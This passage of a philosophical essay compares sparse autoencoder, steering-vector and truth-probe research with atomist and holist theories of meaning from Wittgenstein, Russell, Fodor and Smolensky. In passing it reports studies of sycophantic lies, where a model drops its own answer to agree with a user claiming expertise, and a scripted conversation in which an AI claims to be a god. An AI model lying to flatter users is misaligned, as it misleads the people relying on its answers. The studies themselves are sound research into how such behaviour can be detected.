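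### Whether the circle is one larger atom

An atomist can reply that the weekday circle is itself an atom, and that researchers were only wrong to assume that every atom has one dimension. The revised superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues has this form. It says that an activation is a sum

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each f is a short list of numbers, such as a position on the weekday circle, and each V gives that feature its own small space within the activation. These spaces are nearly at right angles to one another. Each feature is irreducible and rarely active. If every f is a single number, this is the formula for ordinary features again.

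The reply still allows for many features, and researchers can study the weekday circle without first understanding the feature for French. It also keeps the idea that features combine by addition. But the atomist now has to look for independence between whole features rather than between directions. Wittgenstein made a similar change when he replaced single propositions with scales.

But the new atoms are not simple. The weekday circle contains positions in a definite order, with distances between them. An atom like this is incompatible with the *Tractatus*, though Russell might have accepted it, since he eventually settled for units that we do not know to be complex.

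Anyone who gives this reply must also give up the idea that we can find each day's meaning by studying one direction. A position on the circle represents Tuesday partly because it comes after Monday and before Wednesday. Wittgenstein held that a difference of degree is an internal relation, and the distance between two positions on the circle seems to be one too, since we cannot change it without moving at least one of them. Bradley's complaint that we misdescribe a part when we remove it from its whole is therefore fair for positions on the circle, but it does not follow that we misdescribe the circle when we separate it from the rest of the network.

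The reply may be too easy, because an atomist could combine any two features that turn out to depend on each other and call the result one atom. If we did this often enough, the only atom left would be the entire activation, which would be a form of monism.

The definition of an irreducible feature only loosely limits such mergers. Applied strictly, it would often combine two ordinary features just because their strengths were related, unless some rotation removed the dependence. Researchers therefore have to decide how much dependence to tolerate, and Engels and colleagues admit that their measures of reducibility may be subjective. The result also depends on which texts researchers use, because the definition concerns how often different values occur together. In principle, the same directions in the same network could count as one feature on one set of texts and as two on another.

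Causal tests offer a better reason to merge directions. If the effect of changing one coordinate depends on the value of another, we have a reason to treat the two as a unit, however often their values occur together in text. Engels and colleagues describe their definition as purely statistical, and it includes no such test. But for the days of the week, their interventions support the same conclusion as their statistics, so an atomist has good grounds for counting the circle as one feature.

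## Whether there are simplest features and one correct list of them

The weekday circle has an internal order, so anyone who counts it as an atom accepts that some atoms have structure. Other features might still be simple. The strong feature hypothesis also requires a definite list of features, so we need to test both whether analysis ends in simple features and whether it ends in the same ones however we carry it out.

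Whole numbers have simplest factors, the primes, and each number has only one correct list of them. We can first split 60 into 6 × 10 or 4 × 15, but we always end with 2, 2, 3 and 5. Addition gives no such list, because we can write 60 as 30 + 30 or 59 + 1, and if we allow fractions, we can split every part again. Vectors have the same problem, because any vector is the sum of two others in infinitely many ways. So geometry alone doesn't make any direction simple. If some directions are a network's basic features, something else must make them basic, such as how the network uses them.

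### Splitting, absorption and composition

The sparsity penalty in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has side effects, which tend to get worse as the SAE gets larger.

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Bricken and colleagues, who found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, this latent split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. A punctuation latent can likewise split into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The larger SAE then has no latent for punctuation in general, even if the network uses that category.

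Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) studied a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was no longer active on "Lily", because a new latent for that name had taken over. Someone who labelled the matching latent "women's names" would be right almost everywhere, but would wrongly conclude from its inactivity on "Lily" that the model does not treat Lily as a woman's name.

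The sparsity penalty favours absorption for the same reason that it favours a halfway latent for two independent features. If the network stores "female" and "Lily" in perpendicular directions, a Lily latent that points halfway between them can rebuild the activation by itself with a strength of about 1.41, whereas separate latents for the two features would have a total strength of 2. Independent features need a third latent to get this reduction, but no extra latent is needed here because "Lily" never occurs without "female".

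Feature composition is the merging of features that could occur separately. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). If the network represents colours and shapes separately, six directions are enough, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. An SAE with six latents uses two of them for every figure. An SAE with nine latents can instead use one latent for each colour-shape pair, which lowers the total latent activation per figure from 2 to 1.41. With ten colours and ten shapes, a list of separate features would have 20 entries and a list of pairs would have 100.

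The nine-latent SAE has separate latents for blue squares and blue circles but none for blue. This is a mistake if later layers of the network respond to blue things of any shape. But if a later layer does something special with blue squares, a researcher may need a latent for that combination. Standard SAE training does not take later layers into account, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

### Taking latents apart

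Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members have no smaller components. To test whether SAEs find such a set, they used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2, and two trained on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

The first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and usually gets worse if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the same content counts twice. There were too many combinations to test, so the researchers sorted latents by how closely their directions matched.

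Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents of the next smaller one. One of these was a latent for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The other latents resembled ones the smaller SAE already had, and some resembled several of them, as we would expect if they were composed of those latents.

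The second method looks for parts within latents. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE to rebuild the directions of 49,152 latents from 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. They then gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

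This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are not simple, but it does not show that the meta-latents are simple. An SAE will split any vectors it is given into parts, and the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Some of the parts also seem incidental to what the latent represents. The Einstein latent had a part for beginning with a capital E, and a latent for the Android operating system had one for "Californian cities". As with Grindrod's strips of paper, the parts of a direction may not be parts of a meaning.

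The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of SAEs of similar size trained directly on GPT-2, which supports the idea that larger SAEs combine what smaller ones keep apart. This makes a canonical list hard to find, because smaller SAEs miss features and larger ones contain compounds. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size is likely to give a list both complete and atomic, though they remained unsure whether canonical units exist.

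### Changing the training objective

If the sparsity penalty causes absorption and composition, a different objective might prevent them. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, for this purpose. Their main version has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. It must rebuild each activation five times, using the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full list. Training minimises the sum of the five errors:

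‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + ‖h − ĥ₃‖² + ‖h − ĥ₄‖² + ‖h − ĥ₅‖²

Here h is the activation and each ĥ is one of the reconstructions. Suppose the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "Lily" comes later. The first reconstruction cannot use the Lily latent, so the SAE reconstructs "Lily" poorly unless the latent for female words stays active.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma 2 2B by looking for latents that represent a word's first letter. With about 40 latents active at a time, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. Its drawbacks were moderate, as it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

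Much absorption therefore comes from the training objective and reveals little about the network. But the Matryoshka SAE does not produce a list of simples like those in the *Tractatus*, because it keeps both "female" and "Lily", and "Lily" implies "female". Researchers also choose the sizes of the nested groups, which affects how general the earliest latents are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

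### Wittgenstein's second thoughts about simples

Wittgenstein came to reject the idea that things have simple parts regardless of how we describe them. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, he says that Russell's individuals and his own earlier objects were primary elements in the ancient sense, things we can only name (section 46). He asks what the simple parts of a chair are (section 47). They might be pieces of wood, molecules or atoms, and the question has no answer until we say what kind of composition we have in mind. Similarly, a chessboard may consist of 64 squares, or of two colours and a pattern.

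Section 48 describes a small language for grids of nine coloured squares. It has one letter for each of four colours, and a sentence lists the colours in order. Wittgenstein says he does not know whether such a grid has four elements or nine, and that it doesn't matter as long as nobody is misled. In section 49 he adds that the letter R can be a name when someone is learning the vocabulary, but a complete description when someone uses it to report a single red square.

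In section 60, Wittgenstein considers the statement that a broom is in the corner. We could analyse it as a statement about a stick, a brush and how they are attached, but the speaker need not have been thinking of the stick or the brush. If we asked someone to bring "the broomstick and the brush which is fitted on to it", they would wonder why we had put it so oddly. A few sections later, he imagines people who have names for two-coloured rectangles but not for single colours, and asks in what sense those names need analysis. The SAE with nine latents similarly has latents for combinations but not for their components.

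These examples show that "simple" needs a standard, but they don't rule one out. A shop that sells replacement brushes has a good reason to treat a broom as two things. For a network, an obvious standard is what later layers respond to, but it may not give a single answer, since one layer could respond to blue in general and another to blue squares.

By 1932, Wittgenstein had criticised himself for confusing logical analysis with chemical analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his atomism, he was not entitled to assume that each statement has one final analysis, because he had never fully specified the procedure or said what an analysis must preserve. Researchers who train SAEs have an explicit procedure, and it preserves the activations as accurately as sparsity allows. But the same activations for colours and shapes can be described with a list of six features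 or a list of nine, so preserving the activations does not settle which list is right.

Fodor's problem of what remains of "red" without "coloured" raises a similar difficulty. Vectors may seem to avoid this problem, since we can subtract any vector from another and get a definite result. But suppose we write the activation for red as c + r and the activation for blue as c + b, where c stands for "coloured". We can add any vector v to c and subtract it from both remainders:

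(c + v) + (r − v) = c + r

(c + v) + (b − v) = c + b

If everything coloured has exactly one colour, always at the same strength, we could move a shared part of every colour's direction into "coloured" without changing any activation. The activations therefore do not determine how much of "red" belongs to "coloured". Similarly, if every figure has one colour and one shape at fixed strengths, we could add a vector v to every colour and subtract it from every shape, and the activations would stay the same. Even someone who knew that there were six features could not work out their directions from the activations alone.

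### Different lists from the same data

If SAEs find a network's one correct list of features, two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same data in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random initial weights.

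The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the latents one to one and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). Only 42% of latents qualified. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and an SAE with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

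The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all nine. About 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. These unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss features that people would recognise.

A larger experiment suggests that the more important latents are also more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had one in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents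 were active less often, and many responded to fragments of words.

Together, the directions of the unstable latents covered a limited region of the activation space, and this region was nearly the same across runs, so the latents were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run uses different axes within the region, much as an SAE can divide a feature manifold into latents in more than one way.

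They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. A point in a plane has two coordinates, so many mixtures of 20 features produce the same point. This test shows that the explanation could be right, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

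More training data makes latents more stable, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million, so an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents stabilize.

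Agreement between runs would not prove that a list is correct either. If the sparsity penalty favours a latent for blue squares, every run may learn one. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents. But they explained only 83% of the variance, while SAEs that keep only the largest latent activations explained 89% with a similar number of active latents.

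### Comparisons with random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores can be used to choose between lists of features. They trained some SAEs normally and kept important parts of others random. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.

The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against the normal ones' 0.90 on whether a description of a latent predicts when it is active, and 0.69 against 0.72 on whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a text's language. On changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. Learning does make a difference, since an SAE with completely fixed random directions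 explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one.

Checking whether latents reappear across training runs can reveal failures that interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The latents could still get high interpretability scores, but few reappeared from run to run.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data for which they knew the correct list of features. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and they gave each SAE the right number of latents and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs still explained about 71% of the variance. So SAEs can fail to find the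 correct list even when one exists, and their disagreements about real networks do not show that those networks lack one.

### When the features can be recovered

Under some conditions, activations do determine their features. If only one feature were active at a time, the activations would lie on lines from the origin, one for each feature. If two were active at a time and their strengths varied independently, the activations for each pair would fill part of a plane. The planes for blue squares and blue circles would then meet along the direction for blue.

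Memorising pairs also loses its advantage when strengths vary. The six separate directions can exactly rebuild a figure that is strongly blue but only weakly square, whereas a latent for blue squares cannot, because its proportion of blue to square is fixed.

Ghosh and colleagues proved a more general result about SAEs trained on different amounts of data. As the data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of them will learn the same latents as one trained on all of them, provided that four conditions hold:

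- Both SAEs have the same design and objective.
- Their average errors on the data approach the same long-run values.
- Training comes close to the best solution for the data.
- All the best solutions have the same latents, apart from their order.

The last condition, called identifiability, assumes the uniqueness that is in dispute. The theorem shows what follows if the SAE's objective has one best list of features, but it doesn't show that such a list exists. Even if one list is best for that objective, the network may not use it.

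Korznikov and colleagues had one clear success with artificial data. When all 3,200 features were equally common, an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents for each input recovered 99.9% of the features. An atomist can fairly conclude that the idea of a unique list is coherent and that an SAE can sometimes find the list. But these features were independent and the researchers knew how many there were, while in a language model many features are related and nobody knows the number.

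### Units that are simple for a purpose

An atomist can also accept relative simplicity, as Russell eventually did. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines an atomic unit as one that we do not divide further within a chosen way of explaining the network. Ideally, these units would match the concepts we want to use one to one. An SAE with too few latents must leave out concepts or mix them together, while one with too many will have duplicates or latents that are never active. The right number of latents therefore depends on which concepts we choose and how finely we divide them.

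This standard still excludes some lists. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation tended to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An average that counts every latent equally can hide this problem.

Williams and colleagues go further and question whether researchers should look for one true decomposition at all. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. They can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in one explanation, and in another explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues argue that the best decomposition of a network may likewise depend on whether we want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. On this view, feature splitting is not necessarily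 a defect. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several sizes of SAE and use whichever suits the task.

Pluralism explains splitting well, because "punctuation" and "comma" are descriptions at different levels and both can be correct. It explains less convincingly why SAEs of the same size disagree when only their random starting points differ, since researchers were asking the same question each time. Pluralism also does not make every list acceptable. Williams and colleagues want to judge decompositions by how well they support prediction, intervention and causal understanding. If a model treats Lily as a woman's name, a latent for every woman's name except Lily will mislead anyone who uses it to predict how the model handles women's names.

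## Whether a feature keeps its meaning in every context

Researchers usually label a latent once and then rely on that label wherever the latent is active. This assumes fixed meaning, one of the atomist claims. We need to ask whether a direction responds to the same thing, and has the same effect, in every context. We also need to ask whether its meaning depends on its relations to other representations, because if it does, we could not learn the meaning from the direction alone.

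Whether a feature keeps its meaning in every context is a separate question from whether its meaning depends on other features. The word "today" refers to a different day every day, but not because other words have changed their meanings. A bishop in chess moves the same way in every game, but it is a bishop only because of its role among the other pieces. A direction in a neural network could likewise keep the same meaning in every context and still get that meaning from its relations to other features.

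### Coffee in a cup

In the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists argued about connectionism, the view that neural networks are good models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that thoughts, like sentences, have parts in a definite structure, and that the content of the whole depends on the contents of the parts and how they fit together. For example, *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains that the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

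Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence was that people who can think one thing can also think related things. For example, anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. They explained this by supposing that both thoughts have the same parts, and that each part contributes roughly the same content to both. The explanation fails if "loves" means something different whenever the words around it change.

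The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that networks do have parts, but that these vary with context. He took his example from Pylyshyn, who had suggested in a 1984 debate that we could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern of activity for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee.

Smolensky imagined a network with units for properties such as "upright container with a handle", "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Subtracting the representation of an empty cup from that of a cup of coffee removes the handle but leaves the contact with porcelain, so the result represents coffee as it occurs in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee or a coffee tree gives a different result, and the result for the tree presumably includes no hot liquid.

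Smolensky concluded that a network has many patterns for coffee, which share what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. They overlap enough for the network to process them in similar ways. Smolensky wrote that the context of a symbol in this kind of network is inside the symbol, rather than in the other symbols around it, as it is in a sentence.

An atomist can reply that only the compound changes. The unit for "hot liquid" means the same thing whether the liquid is in a cup or a pan, so the basic units keep their meanings. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly said that theories like Smolensky's still contain representations but "slice them thinner". Smolensky made up the units for his example, so it shows how meaning could vary with context but doesn't show that this happens in real networks.

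The example does suggest a test. If a network stored coffee as one direction and simply added it to whatever else was present, the container would make no difference:

(cup + coffee) − cup = coffee

(can + coffee) − can = coffee

We can therefore carry out the subtraction in many contexts and see whether the results agree.

### Whether a steering vector has the same effect on every input

Researchers commonly make a steering vector from many pairs of texts, one with a behaviour and one without it. For each pair, they subtract the model's activations on the text without the behaviour from its activations on the text with it, and then they average the differences. Adding this average to the activations on new inputs should make the behaviour more likely.

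Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this method on Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they built a vector from 250 examples and tried it on 500 others, measuring whether the model's preference moved towards the answer that showed the behaviour.

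The average effect was positive, but the vectors moved the preference the wrong way on about a third of the inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. They worked best for behaviours where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. In Smolensky's terms, the coffee stays nearly the same in every container for some behaviours but changes with the container for others.

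The researchers also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, examples or a finished answer. The cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.07 (almost a right angle) to 0.86. Yet the vectors worked about equally well, so one vector working well does not show that it is the only direction for a behaviour.

Braun (2026) suggests in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that the model represents the unreliable behaviours in some format other than a single direction. Alternatively, the set of questions may mix several behaviours under one name. Both explanations count against the assumption that every named behaviour has one direction. However, the experiments cover one old model and one type of question, so the figure of one third may not apply to newer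 models.

A vector can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied function vectors, which are extracted while a model works through examples of a task and then added to its activations to make it perform that task. The study kept a task the same but changed which output label went with which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse to match and remained partly tied to the old label. Someone who tested only the original labels might have concluded that the vector meant "correct answer".

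The same study compared each function vector with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four alternatives ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54, but three alternatives built from other structured directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. So in at least some models, a successful intervention may be weak evidence of what the particular direction means.

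Some vectors work only where their concept is already relevant. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built a vector for each of several mathematical concepts by taking the average activation for texts about that concept and subtracting the average across all concepts. He then added the vector for a general concept to a model that was writing about a more specific one, as one might add "rectangle" to a text about squares. In a model with 7 billion weights, this raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 occurrences per 100 words at the highest useful strength. But when the prompt was an ordinary question, such as how many seconds there are in a week, concept vectors almost never made the model use their concept's name.

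The Golden Gate Bridge latent had a much more uniform effect, since amplifying it brought the bridge into conversations on any subject. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also stress that it responds to the bridge in different wordings and languages and in pictures. This latent comes close to what an atomist would hope to find. The range from it to the least reliable steering vectors suggests that only some directions have a fixed meaning, and that researchers have to check each one.

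### Directions for truth

Truth is a harder test of whether a feature keeps its meaning than a bridge is, because statements on any subject can be true or false. To find a truth direction, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations for true statements from activations for false ones. They then test the probe on statements of another kind. One measure is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0.

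Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same type. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, because they classified true negations as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

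The early probes may have found a direction with a stable meaning other than truth. For example, a direction that tracked whether a city and a country belong together would rank "Paris" and "France" above "Paris" and "Australia" whether or not the sentence contained "not". It would classify every positive sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues also conclude that early probes may capture surface features, and that the model has not yet computed truth at those layers. So when a direction seems to change its meaning, the researchers may have mislabeled it.

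A probe can also fail in a new context even when the model has a direction that works there. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one type of truth generally worked on the others, which included definitions, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the types together worked well on all of them, including sycophantic lies.

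Ying and colleagues concluded that some of the model's truth directions work everywhere, some work for only a single type, and others fall in between. A probe trained on one type can pick up a mixture of these directions. The general direction supports atomism because it tracks truth across very different contexts.

Steering complicates this result. Adding the more specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but adding the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model therefore did not seem to rely on the general direction when answering, even though that direction had the most stable meaning for researchers.

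### Changes within one conversation

A probe's readings can change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. The probes' readings reversed too, with wrong answers now on the "factual" side.

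This first direction might have represented whichever answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added examples with opposite-day instructions to the training data. They found a direction that still identified factual answers under those instructions. They then had the model process a prewritten conversation in which an AI makes increasingly strange claims about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, and finally calls itself a god. By the end, the readings for questions about chakras had reversed, while those for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

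The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions. The readings hardly changed after the model wrote a science fiction story instead of taking part in a conversation, so the content alone does not explain the effect. When the model played two sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings moved back and forth as it switched roles.

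The direction may have kept the same meaning even though its readings changed. Perhaps it always represents what is true according to the role the model is playing, and the role in the chakra conversation had unusual views about chakras but ordinary views about science. The stable readings for science questions fit this description. If so, "factual" was the wrong label, but a better one might apply in every context.

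The steering results are harder to explain this way. The researchers found another direction that made the model more likely to answer yes in simple contexts. When they added it after the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to answer no. After a conversation about consciousness, its effect was much the same as before. Since they added the same direction each time, its effect must have depended on the rest of the model's state. However, the earlier readings used a different direction, so the experiment does not show that the factuality direction also changes its effects.

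These results matter for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because an SAE uses the same list of directions at every point in a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that SAEs also assume that concepts occur independently over time and follow the same statistics throughout. Language does not work like this, since we can infer a lot about the rest of a story from its start. The researchers propose splitting each activation into a part that can be predicted from the earlier text and a part that is new. The activation can still be broken into parts, but what counts as a part now depends on the context.

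### Meaning as use in the network

Smith proposed that a feature's meaning is what the network does with it, adapting Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He saw no reason to expect the network to use a feature the same way in every context.

Smith's example came from small language models he was studying with SAEs. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man lost are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "man". Several latents seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. But when Smith looked at the texts that activated them most strongly, many of these latents seemed to have a narrower role. Someone who labelled them from those texts would have missed what they did in the agreement circuit.

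In Smith's example, a latent could keep the same meaning in every context. A latent for plural nouns in legal documents, for instance, would carry the information that a noun is plural wherever it was active, and the circuit might use only that information and not the legal context. The example is therefore better evidence against the usual method of labelling latents than against the claim that their meanings are fixed.

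Beckmann and Queloz also connect features with their use, but see less instability. Training rewards a model for distinguishing the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction helps it predict text. The model therefore learns a feature because of how the feature affects its output. Those effects can be consistent, as they largely are for the Golden Gate Bridge, so a feature's meaning may be fixed even if it consists in the feature's use.

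If Smith is right, a feature does not have its meaning by itself, because how the network uses a direction depends on the weights and the other representations the direction interacts with. His view therefore leads to semantic holism.

### Meaning as nearness to other items

Grindrod defends a holist account of how language models represent meaning. It starts from the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. A model trained only on text learns from these patterns and gives words with similar meanings nearby vectors. We usually can't interpret the individual coordinates of a word's vector, but we can interpret its distances from the vectors of other words. Grindrod concludes that these models represent the meaning of "king" by its nearness to words such as "queen" and "prince".

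Sparse autoencoders seemed to threaten this account by suggesting that features are more basic than words. Grindrod found that latents do not look like the parts of word meanings, so he treats them as further items of the same kind as words. Similar latents also lie near each other, so we can add them to the network of words, where items with more similar meanings have stronger connections. On this view, a feature for royalty is a neighbor of the word "king" in the network rather than a part of its meaning.

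This shows that holists can accommodate features, but not that nearness gives features their meanings. An atomist could say that each latent has its own meaning because of what it responds to, and that latents with similar meanings are near each other as a result. Similarly, Lyon is closer to Paris than to Tokyo, but those distances don't make it Lyon. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know whether a latent could keep its meaning if its relations to the others changed, and we can't learn that from a map of existing latents.

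Nearness also leaves out relations that have a direction. The distance between "square" and "rectangle" is the same both ways, but every square is a rectangle and only some rectangles are squares. Gangloff tested this with a diagram of mathematical concepts in which arrows run from each structure to the more general ones that include it. The distances between his concept vectors reflected how far apart concepts were in the diagram, but not the direction of the arrows. The models' activations did contain related information, since a probe could use them to tell whether a particular object was an instance of a given structure.

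Semantic holism is compatible with this, because it is only the view that relations help to fix meaning, and those relations need not be nearness. But the connections in Grindrod's network have no direction, so the network cannot fully describe what the models represent about these concepts.

### Whether features can be counted

Grindrod adds the condition that not every direction counts as a feature. A network of meanings needs separate items to connect, but directions are continuous, so there is always another between any two. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features and no clear way to draw a network of them.

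Grindrod answers that most of the directions between features have no meaning. We should not expect to find a third feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are near each other, but we have no reason to suppose that a latent for another person lies between them. Grindrod allows that a few meanings seem continuous, such as how tall someone must be to count as tall.

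Many positions between the days on the circle that represents the days of the week have meanings too, such as "very early on Monday". Treating the days as seven separate items leaves out these positions, and adding an item for every possible time would make the items impossible to count.

We could keep holism without requiring features to be countable. Nobody can list every position on a curve, but there are still distances between them, so relations could help fix the meanings of those positions without forming a network of separate items. Smolensky also thought that separate categories can emerge at a higher level from an underlying continuous system. Grindrod's condition therefore applies to his picture of a network, not to semantic holism in general.

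### Fodor and Lepore's objection

If an item's meaning depends on all its relations, any change in the network may alter every meaning in it. Two people whose beliefs differed at all would then mean something different by every word, so they could never agree or disagree about anything. Fodor and Lepore took this as a reason to reject holism. The same problem would arise for two language models, or for one model before and after a little more training.

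Holists usually reply that communication requires only similar meanings, not identical ones. According to Grindrod, the main point of Fodor and Lepore's objection is that holists have no good account of similarity of meaning. Distances between words within one network do not solve the problem, because two words can be near each other in one network and far apart in another. We would need a way to compare the networks, and their axes have no obvious connection to each other.

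Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell offered a solution in 2000. They compared the pattern of distances among the items in one network with the pattern in another, without matching the axes. For example, one network might represent three words in two dimensions, while another uses three:

| Word | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| pond | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| lake | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
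| sea | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

The coordinates have little in common, but the relations are identical. In both networks, the cosine similarity is 0.8 between "pond" and "lake", 0.6 between "lake" and "sea", and 0 between "pond" and "sea". Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours and found that the distances matched closely even when the networks received the colours in different formats or had different numbers of neurons. Grindrod and his co-authors similarly propose that two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

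Fodor and Lepore could object that this comparison assumes what it is supposed to explain. To say that "lake" has the same neighbours in both networks, we must already know which item in one corresponds to "pond" in the other. We can match words by their spelling, though this doesn't guarantee that they share a meaning, but internal features have no spelling to match.

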